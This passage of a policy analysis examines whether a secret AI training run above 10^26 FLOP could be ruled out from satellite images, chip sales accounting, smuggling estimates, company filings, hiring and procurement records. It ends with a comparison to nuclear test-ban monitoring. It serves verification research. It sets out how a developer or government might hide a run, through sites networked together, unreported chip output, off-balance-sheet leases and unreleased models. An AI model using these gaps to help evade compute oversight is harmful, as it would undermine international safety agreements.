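To see how far the approach could go, Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical 10 GW training run. It chose 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one, connected by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Together the data centers could perform 5×10^28 operations in about 100 days. The main obstacle is the amount of data, because each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Distance matters less, because light can travel the length of the network in 24 milliseconds, while each training step would take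 about five seconds of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen the run by five days at most.

A project like that would be conspicuous. Each of the 23 sites would be large enough for satellite analysts to notice, and laying thousands of kilometers of fiber takes permits and construction crews. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a network has more parts that can fail. The worrying finding in its study is that an analyst can't rule out a site just because it is too small for the whole run. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the sites of concern include any group under one developer's control with a combined power of a few tens of megawatts.

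Grid monitoring is poorly suited to recognizing a group of data centers working on one job. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* notes that a grid operator watching three substations that serve data centers sees three separate alarm panels, even if the data centers are all working on the same job. The paper proposes an index of how closely the substations' loads move together, but only the operator has the data needed to calculate it.

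Reinforcement learning is probably the easiest part of training to spread across several sites because, as Transformer notes, the sites mostly generate practice answers and need to exchange results less often. Its load also already resembles that of inference. The more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the less an analyst can expect either one very large site or a strong, regular pattern in power use.

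### Training over the ordinary internet

A developer could go further and connect many small groups of chips over the internet, without dedicated cables. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs of this kind had used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time. The compute used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet was probably technically feasible, but that the groups attempting it were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

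If both growth rates had held for the year since then, the gap would now be about 250-fold. But the frontier has since reached almost 10^27 FLOP with GPT-6 Astra, about 1,600 times the largest internet run in Epoch AI's review. The gap has grown unless someone has since completed a much larger internet run.

For the journalist's claim, though, the relevant comparison is with the agreement's fixed limit, not with the frontier. Epoch AI put the useful speed of the largest internet network at 9×10^17 operations a second. In six months, that network could perform about 1.4×10^25 operations, a seventh of the 10^26 limit. One year of growth at the earlier rate would take it past the limit.

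The existing networks are currently a poor way to hide a training run. They depend on volunteers or paid contributors and recruit them openly, which makes them some of the easiest training projects for an outsider to follow. A government that wanted secrecy would have little reason to invite strangers to take part. However, watching large buildings cannot rule out training runs small enough for these networks to carry out, and the size of those runs is growing.

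### Do a few owners hold all the chips?

Heim and Pilz, who had doubted how much satellite images can show, told Transformer that fears about training across many sites are overstated. They think only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even if the work is split among sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and anyone else would need a lot of money, fiber and scarce sites to assemble enough chips.

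The argument for watching only about a dozen owners is persuasive for the largest runs. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. A six-month run of 10^28 FLOP would need about a tenth of them, and very few owners could supply that many. But a six-month run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 16,300, or 0.1%. Many more companies could have that many, so the list of owners to watch would be much longer than a dozen.

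Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. They describe Europe's chips as scattered over clusters that are individually too small for frontier work, and argue that training across sites, which has matured rapidly since 2023, could turn them into a single resource. This would require no new chips, so an analyst who had dismissed each cluster as too small would have to reconsider them as a group.

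Kryś and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think training across sites makes runs harder to detect, although they agree that it doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Their view is closer to Heim and Pilz's than it looks, because Heim and Pilz mostly describe what a government could do with purchase records and the cooperation of cloud companies, while the loss of detectability most affects people who can only watch buildings. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study of whether developers could avoid oversight by training across sites, Rahman (2026) recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting, none of which requires identifying the right building from overhead images.

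## Accounting for the chips

An analyst can also start from the chips instead of the buildings. A few companies make AI chips, and estimating how many they have sold is easier than finding every place that could hold the chips. If nearly all of them are in data centers that the analyst has checked, the rest may be too few for a forbidden run, wherever they are.

The method is bookkeeping:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips located − chips worn out

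To establish the journalist's claim, an analyst must leave fewer than about 16,300 H100-equivalents (H100e) unaccounted for, because that many could perform 10^26 FLOP in six months. Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the analyst would have to account for about 99.92 percent of them.

A larger remainder means only that the accounting can't rule out a run. It is not a sign of cheating, because the missing chips may be in a warehouse or in a lawful data center that nobody has mapped.

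### Why it helps that there are few makers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips partly because they are more directly tied than buildings to the activity an agreement would restrict, and partly because their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, a few companies make the fast memory those chips use, and a specialized packaging step joins the two. IFP reports that in 2026 TSMC and the major memory suppliers had far more orders than they could fill, and that some customers were offering double the usual price. With supply that tight, a large secret order would probably leave another customer short.

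The paper proposes first counting all AI chips, then monitoring them continuously so that none can disappear. Governments could start with inspectors and security cameras, without waiting for tracking hardware on the chips. The journalist's analyst has to work out from public records how many chips the makers sold.

### What the public records show

Most makers don't publish the number of AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a public database of sales estimates based on earnings reports, company statements, analysts' research and news coverage. The quality of the evidence varies a lot between makers.

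| Maker | Main public records | Known errors and disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarterly revenue, reported prices, executives' statements | Estimate for the newest generation about 15% below the company's total |
| Google | Revenue of its supplier Broadcom, estimated production costs | Price estimates for one chip from $8,000 to $13,000 |
| Amazon | A company statement, estimates for its data centers | First estimate 1.8 times too high |
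| AMD | Data center revenue, reported prices | AI chips' share of that revenue mostly undisclosed |
| Huawei | Analysts' and press estimates | From 200,000 to about 805,000 chips for 2025 |
| Cambricon | Annual report, analysts' estimates | Chip's speed uncertain |
| Others | Scattered statements | Left out, probably under 10% of the world total |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the most confidence in the Nvidia figures. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among the types of chip, using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold.

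A chip count derived from revenue depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's revenue outside China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, is about $126 billion. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. The difference of about 800,000 chips is enough for some 50 six-month training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and, counted in the usual way, 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, again excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Those estimates are good for an outsider, but a Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the model fell short by roughly 850,000 H100e even after subtracting its overcount of Hoppers.

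The agreement between the model and Huang's figures is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers fixed a programming error, after which their Hopper count exceeded Nvidia's figure. They then raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to its earlier level. Adjusting an uncertain price to fit a known total is reasonable, but the total is then no longer an independent test of the price.

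The Amazon estimate was further off. Epoch AI estimated that two large data centers held about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, then roughly guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. Its first published total was 2.5 million. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The difference is about 730,000 H100e. A bank's forecast, made a year earlier from TSMC's packaging capacity, was much closer, which suggests that it is useful to count chips at the packaging stage.

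Customs data can show individual shipments, but they are poor evidence of the total shipped. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At $25,000 a chip, that would buy only about 540 H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips named explicitly in the available documents. The count would miss chips labelled "computer parts", for example.

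### Located chips and worn-out chips

Only a census of data centers helps with the second entry, the chips that the analyst has located. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes databases of who owns AI chips and who uses them, but an analyst who knows that a company owns a million chips still doesn't know which buildings they are in. The public census covers 46 percent of the chips, so more than half are still in the remainder.

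When counting chips to show that a training run did not take place, it is safest to subtract only those whose destruction someone has documented, and public records of that are rare. Epoch AI gives a typical lifespan of three to six years but does not deduct retired chips from its totals. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* found that earlier generations of chips remained in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. A company that retires a chip may also sell it.

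The accounts don't include the chips in phones and ordinary computers, but this probably matters little. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about a tenth of the largest known run and might need proportionally fewer devices, but a government would still have to use tens of millions of them without anyone noticing.

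### Why the error in the total matters most

Suppose an analyst located 19.9 million H100e and counted them without error. If production was exactly 20 million, 100,000 are missing. But if 20 million is an estimate that could be off by 10 percent, production could be as high as 22 million, and up to 2.1 million could be missing. More careful work on the located chips would not reduce that figure.

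This happens because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. An error of 1 percent in a total of 20 million is 200,000 H100e, enough for 12 six-month runs of 10^26 FLOP. To support the journalist's claim, the analyst would need to know the total to within 0.08 percent. Even Nvidia's public figures are too coarse for that, since Huang gave them in whole millions.

Epoch AI also leaves out Microsoft, Meta, Intel and several startups that make chips, which creates the same kind of problem. It thinks these makers together account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. That estimate is sensible, and the omission hardly affects a study of the industry's growth, but 10 percent could be around 2 million H100e.

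Published totals have also changed considerably. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's capacity at more than 15 million H100e, while its later documentation gives about 20 million for sales through 2025. Newer sales data may explain some of the increase. Still, anyone who had used the first figure to set an upper limit on the number of missing chips would have had to revise that limit by millions.

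A higher compute threshold makes the accounting easier, as it does with the census. A six-month run of 10^28 FLOP needs about 8 percent of the 20 million chips, and public estimates of the total may be approaching accuracy to within that margin. Even with such an estimate, the analyst would still have to locate more than nine-tenths of the chips to rule out the run.

### Chinese production

The uncertainty is larger for chips made in China. Nvidia and AMD report their revenue to investors under American securities law, but Huawei is not listed on any stock exchange. Epoch AI relies on other analysts for the number of Huawei's Ascend chips. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000, and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

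Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis and estimates that Huawei's 2025 chips were equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 450,000 to 620,000. If the Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's total output was right, the true figure would be at most about 155,000. Epoch's interval can therefore be right only if the department's estimate is wrong or measures something else. The chips' speed is also uncertain, since published figures for one Ascend model range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second.

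Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is listed in Shanghai and publishes more. In its annual report, it reported producing 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,200 small chips meant for other devices from the sales figure to get about 110,000 AI chips, worth roughly 29,000 H100e. Cambricon therefore made enough chips in a year for a six-month run of 10^26 FLOP. It reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026.

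As Huawei and Cambricon grow, more of the world's chips will come from companies that outsiders know little about. If the Chinese government wanted to hide a training run, it could also tell a domestic chipmaker to leave some of its output out of the published figures, a power it does not have over Nvidia. An analyst who starts from reported sales would then miss the hidden chips in both the total and the remainder, so the accounts could balance even while a run was under way.

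ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The difference between the two ends of that range, 3 million H100e, is enough for more than 180 six-month runs of 10^26 FLOP. For a claim about Chinese territory, the analyst should leave out the computing rented abroad, one of the two largest parts of the total.

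### Smuggled chips

Smuggling changes which country chips are in but not the world total, because Nvidia's revenue includes chips that smugglers later take to China. An analyst checking an agreement between two countries needs an estimate for each country, but sales records can list a chip in Malaysia when it is in Shenzhen.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most detailed public attempt to measure chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought in computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total computing capacity and about 3 percent of the world's. At the upper end, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

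The study begins with 12 documented cases from indictments and investigative journalism, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

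The Megaspeed case is a small example of the bookkeeping method. It worked because someone knew how many chips had been imported and someone else could enter the buildings and count them. Even so, the count showed only that 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e, were somewhere else, and they may or may not have reached China.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates to get from the known cases to a total. The first follows chips as they leave lawful supply chains. It discounts the documented cases for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists are likely to have found. The median estimate of that share is about 25 percent, so each chip counted represents about four smuggled chips. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

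The second estimate is based on the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. For 2024, the study assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

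The biggest weakness is the detection rate. Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected, so the researchers drew on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). They argue the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. The text of the study gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60. Without an allowance for doubtful allegations, the documented 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 at a rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent. The researchers say they can't confidently choose between such rates based on the evidence.

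The known cases are uncertain too. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although it suggests that most of the hardware did.

Blending the two estimates also makes the final range narrower than either original range. That is justified if their errors are independent, but the estimates share several cases, and much of the work behind them draws on the same news reports. Similar results from other researchers are only mildly reassuring for the same reason. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". A CNAS model for 2024 strongly influenced Epoch AI's estimate of the black market, and ChinaTalk based its smuggling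 estimate of 452,000 H100e on the same CNAS figure.

Even the low end of the estimate is far too high to rule out the training run the journalist asked about. The median of 660,000 H100e would be enough for about 20 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, each using 32,500 H100e for 90 days, and the low end would be enough for nine. If each run could take six months, the same chips would be enough for twice as many.

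That doesn't mean there is a hidden stockpile. News reports describe many dealers who sell a few dozen chips at a time, and a violator would have to gather those chips or connect them across sites. Selling them is also legal inside China, so their owners may have little reason to hide them from others there. Many are probably in ordinary data centers, including some already listed in the public census. The study shows that public sales records are a poor guide to how many chips a country has, but it doesn't show what those chips are used for.

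### What two cooperating governments could find

Governments could account for chips much better if they worked together. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the process in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Both governments would order chip makers to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The chips would then move to sites that each side could audit.

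The group estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. That is more than twice the coverage of the public census, but it depends on private records and inspections that the journalist's analyst doesn't have. It still couldn't rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the world had 20 million H100e, the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000, enough for 18 such runs at once, each lasting six months. Under the scenario, the total would reach about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029, and 1.5 percent of that would be 3 million.

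The group does not assume that a cheating government would get all of the missing chips. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that presents the plan, gives a secret Chinese project about 500,000 H100e in one branch, according to the group's comments in an online discussion. That is enough for 15 of the 90-day runs at once. A single run on all of those chips could perform about 3×10^27 operations in six months, three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

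One reader asked why such a project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence when, without a deal, the leading companies would do so about a year after the date of the pause. The plan also requires companies to publish their algorithms, so the secret project could use every improvement. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing power. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project had. The group accepted that some algorithms would leak, and said this was one reason the plan relies more on adding chips than on inventing better methods.

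Their second answer was that someone would probably find the project. The scenario assumes that by 2040 there will be lie detectors and new ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data, and they were very confident that these would reveal the project. Even without such technology, they thought a project of that size was "very likely" to come to light, though they were less sure. The group has also called for more research on secret projects.

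The first answer is a fairly convincing reason not to fear a secret project under Plan A, but it doesn't help with the journalist's claim, because a project can be far behind the rest of the world and still exceed a fixed limit. The answer also depends on the lawful companies continuing to grow. If an agreement limited everyone else to 10^26 FLOP, a violator with 500,000 H100e could train a model with 30 times as much computation as anyone who obeyed.

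The AI Futures Project concedes something similar about a stricter plan, in which the world stops AI development or even dismantles its chip factories. It said a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a real advantage if nobody else was moving forward, though it didn't think the outcome was "obvious either way". A reader who favored dismantling the factories was less worried, arguing that most of the hidden chips would break after about five years and that spies had a better than 70 percent chance of discovering the project. If that reader is right, the world might well learn of the run, but from a government's intelligence service and possibly years after the journalist asked.

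## Job postings, financial filings and other paper traces

A training run also needs money and people, and organizations that spend and hire leave records such as company accounts, job advertisements, public tenders and scientific papers. An analyst can use these records without knowing where the chips are, and clouds don't obscure them as they do satellite images. But a company that obeys the agreement produces much the same paperwork as one that breaks it.

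For each record, the analyst should estimate how likely it would be if the run had taken place and how likely if it had not. The first probability divided by the second is the factor by which the record multiplies the odds of a run. Suppose 90 percent of violators and 80 percent of compliant companies would advertise for engineers to operate large training clusters. Such an advertisement is very weak evidence of a run, because it multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and raises a prior probability of 10 percent to about 11 percent.

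### What a securities filing discloses

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must describe its finances and risks in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Misleading investors in such a filing is illegal, so its figures are more trustworthy than those in a press release. Anthropic published the first version of its filing on October 26, 2026. A week later, it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added its results for July to September.

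Companies record spending on long-lasting assets, such as buildings and chips, as capital spending. Anthropic has mostly rented its computing power, so the cost appears as an operating expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the 2026 money went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third to serving customers.

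Filings also list purchase commitments, which are promises to pay for something later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of that is for Google's cloud. Only $70 billion of the total is due within 12 months, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026).

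This information shows a lot about how much computing Anthropic can use and who supplies it, but much less about what the computers did. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explains that Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different chips at different cloud companies. So even an analyst who knew what Anthropic paid each supplier could not tell from the payments which of them had hosted a training run.

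Filings also come late. If the journalist's agreement had covered the first half of 2026, the analyst would have had to wait almost four months after that period ended for Anthropic's figures.

### How one run disappears in the totals

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI gives $2 an hour as a typical price for renting an H100, so the run would cost about $140 million. The table compares the cost of this run and two larger ones with what several companies spent, or planned to spend, on computing.

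| Computing budget | Amount | Run of 10^26 FLOP ($140 million) | Run of 10^27 FLOP ($1.4 billion) | Run of 10^28 FLOP ($14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all computing, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | 0.3% | 3% | 28% |
| Anthropic, all computing, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | 1.6% | 16% | Over budget |
| OpenAI, research and development, 2024 | $5 billion | 3% | 28% | Over budget |
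| Z.ai, research and development, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 65% | Over budget | Over budget |
| MiniMax, research and development, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 100% | Over budget | Over budget |

The run in the journalist's claim would have been 1.6 percent of Anthropic's computing bill for the half-year, and nobody could spot it in that total because the bill nearly quadrupled from a year earlier. The filing is decent evidence against a run of 10^28 FLOP, which at these prices would have cost more than Anthropic's whole computing bill. But if that run used 8-bit numbers and the rental price was $1.50 an hour, it would have cost only about $5.3 billion, which Anthropic could have paid by giving up most of its other research.

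A company's computing bill is also likely to look the same whether or not a forbidden run took place, because a company that has to pay for its chips anyway will find other work for them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's cloud commitments could put great pressure on its margins if customer demand slowed.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term deals. This expense hardly changes the odds of a run. A company in a hurry to finish a run might well pay extra for chips at short notice, and even at $4 per H100-hour, the money would have paid for about 18 runs of 10^26 FLOP. But serving more customers also takes extra chips, and Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent that quarter, according to *Anthropic’s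 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

### Final runs and the rest of the research budget

Even an analyst who knew a company's exact research spending would have trouble finding a single training run in it, because most research computing goes to other work. Epoch AI tried to separate the two for OpenAI in 2024, using press reports of financial documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research computing and $5 billion for research and development in total.

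Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The final runs, which produced the released versions, cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the research total. The rest paid for things like small trial runs, synthetic training data, and basic research.

These figures are rough, partly because the documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the end of the year. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, each costing $1.50 to $3 an hour, running for 90 to 165 days. The low values together give $130 million and the high values give $1.2 billion, although the values are unlikely to be all low or all high. The range is this wide even for a run known to have taken place, in a cluster that Epoch AI had studied in satellite images.

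The method also can't reveal a secret run, because it starts from the models a company has released. If OpenAI had trained another large model and never released it, Epoch AI would have counted its cost in the other $4.5 billion. That sum would pay for about 32 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million each.

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) analyzed these disclosures for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found that final runs took 22.6 percent of the budget at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the actual computation, since chips tend to sit idle more during experiments.

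For companies this small, a filing can be evidence that a training run did not take place. Denain and Wu assume that MiniMax's and Z.ai's chips ran at about 15 to 35 percent utilization in the first stage of training. At 25 percent, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $225 million, more than either company spent on research computing in the year it disclosed. Using 8-bit numbers would halve the cost, but the run would still have taken four-fifths of MiniMax's budget in a year when it also trained several models for release. So MiniMax probably did not do such a run with the computing it paid for. The evidence is weaker for Z.ai, which also has some equipment of its own and doesn't list the cost of it separately in its prospectus.

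Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. As the largest companies spend more, it becomes harder to tell from their accounts whether a training run of any fixed size took place.

### Companies and states that file little

All this applies only to organizations that publish accounts. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, outsiders know OpenAI's audited results for 2025 because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them. Nobody can count on similar leaks from other unlisted companies, such as ByteDance and Huawei.

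Some computing may also be missing from the accounts of the company that uses it. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, describes a proposed debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The parties reportedly wanted to keep the deal off Anthropic's balance sheet. This is a common and legitimate way to finance expensive equipment, but an analyst adding up a company's computing would have to read its lenders' and landlords' documents as well as its own.

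A government program files nothing with a securities regulator, and its budget may appear under a heading as broad as "defense research" or not at all. The absence of a filing is therefore equally likely whether or not a run took place, so it is not evidence either way.

### Job postings and staff profiles

Hiring has exposed secret projects before. In February 2015, the battery maker A123 Systems sued Apple for hiring away its engineers, and alleged that Apple was building a large battery division. Reporters found from online staff profiles that Apple had also been recruiting from the car industry. Apple did not publicly acknowledge its work on self-driving technology until late 2016.

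Government secrets have come out the same way. In 2015, the activist group Transparency Toolkit published a searchable collection of about 27,000 online profiles of people who had worked in intelligence. Some of them had listed the code names of surveillance programs on their résumés.

These cases show that public traces of staff can reveal a program its owner wants to keep quiet. But both involved many people over several years, and Apple had to recruit from outside because it had never made a car. A frontier AI company already employs people who know how to train a large model. It can move them between projects without advertising a job, and their profiles will still show the same employer and title.

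A lack of job postings is weak evidence that no run took place. Suppose only one violator in ten would need to recruit outsiders, and the analyst would recognize the resulting advertisements as signs of a run half the time. The probability of detection is then 5 percent, so finding nothing lowers a 10 percent prior probability of a run to about 9.5 percent.

Recruitment may become even less revealing as AI takes over more of the research and engineering, because a violator may not need to hire anyone new. Rijo quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

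Postings are more useful for watching newcomers. A ministry that had never trained a large model would have to recruit experienced people, and a sudden wave of departures from a country's AI companies might be noticeable. Even then, the analyst would learn only that a program was probably starting. Apple's recruits showed that it was interested in cars, but no one could have worked out from their résumés what they had built by a given month. (Apple abandoned the project in 2024 without selling a car.) The journalist is asking about one run of a stated size between two dates, and a staff member willing to talk is far more useful for that than any number of profiles.

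### Procurement records

Public bodies often have to publish what they buy. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026, and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 American chips that Chinese institutions are not supposed to have, worth about $1.7 million.

The contracts can be detailed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, bought four Nvidia A100 chips for a "communications management platform". The seller belonged to a state-linked conglomerate and was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Often the chips were a small part of a large order for equipment from several makers, which makes them easy to overlook. The buyers were in at least six cities, from Beijing to Kunming.

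C4ADS used records that any reader can check to establish that restricted chips reach Chinese universities. This method is much less suited to showing that a country has few such chips, because C4ADS could count only the chips named in the records. A six-month training run of 10^26 FLOP needs nearly 300 times as many chips as C4ADS found.

Tenders also show only what a buyer wanted, which may differ from what it got. In one of the examples, Shanghai Maritime University sought bids to supply two data center chips and ten gaming cards, but it had not yet awarded the contract. Private companies don't have to publish tenders, and governments generally exempt secret purchases from publication. An analyst who finds no tender for 16,000 chips has learned very little, because a government planning a forbidden run would be very unlikely to publish one.

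A purchase of networking equipment might be a better clue than a purchase of chips. Peking University's health science center ordered one of Nvidia's Quantum-2 switches, which provide fast connections between chips, for work on medical AI. One switch is no evidence of a large training run, but such a run depends on these connections, so a public order for hundreds of switches would at least be a reason to ask what they were for.

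### Models that nobody releases

The most familiar sign of a training run is a new model. When a company releases one, outsiders can estimate how much computation went into it. But a violator could keep the model for its own use, at least until the agreement expired. Lawful companies also train models they never release, as Denain and Wu mention, so an analyst who learned of an unreleased model would still not know whether it broke the limit.

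Even if a violator releases its model, it may do so too late to help the journalist. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024, and the company released it in February 2025. If a violator took as long, a model that finished training on the last day of the journalist's six months would not be released for another five months.

A released model's name and quality are poor guides to the size of its training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 100 times more training computation for each new numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern. An analyst who trusted the pattern would have wrongly concluded that an enormous run had taken place.

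### Flyorov and the missing papers

Sometimes the absence of publications is itself a clue. Physicists published about a hundred papers on nuclear fission in the year after it was discovered. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. In early 1942, he looked through foreign journals in a university library to see how others had responded to the discovery. He found no response and almost nothing else on fission. The leading American fission physicists had stopped publishing on the subject.

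Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. He was right. American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940, and by the time he wrote, the government was paying for research toward a bomb. Soviet spies had also reported on the Allied work, so it is hard to say how much difference the letter made.

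His inference worked because the silence would have been surprising without a secret program. The silence still had an innocent explanation, since many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar. Suppose the papers had a 90 percent chance of disappearing if there was a bomb program and a 30 percent chance if there was none. The silence would then triple the odds of a bomb program, so someone who had thought one 10 percent likely should have raised that estimate to 25 percent.

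Silence about frontier training is much less surprising today, because the largest American AI companies publish little about how they train their models, for commercial reasons. They would publish equally little if they were hiding a forbidden run. Flyorov's method is more promising for developers that still publish a lot, including several in China. If one of them suddenly stopped describing its models, and its best-known researchers stopped writing papers, an analyst would have good reason to look more closely.

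Continued publication is much weaker evidence that there is no secret program, because the developer may be publishing only its lawful work. And while silence can point to a secret program, it doesn't show what the program has achieved. Flyorov could tell from a library in 1942 that the Americans were probably trying to build a bomb, but not whether they had built a working reactor, which they first did that December.

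## Nuclear test bans: ruling out an event above a stated size

People who monitor nuclear testing have to support a claim much like the journalist's, that no forbidden event took place anywhere on a large territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. An underground explosion sends seismic waves thousands of kilometers, across any border. Monitors can therefore say with confidence that no explosion above a certain size took place, even if they have never entered the country.

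The treaty is not yet in force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its organization, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring network with 307 of a planned 337 facilities. Some facilities record underwater sound or very low-pitched sound in the air, some sample the air for radioactive material, and others are seismic stations, which matter most for detecting underground tests.

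### What the network can rule out

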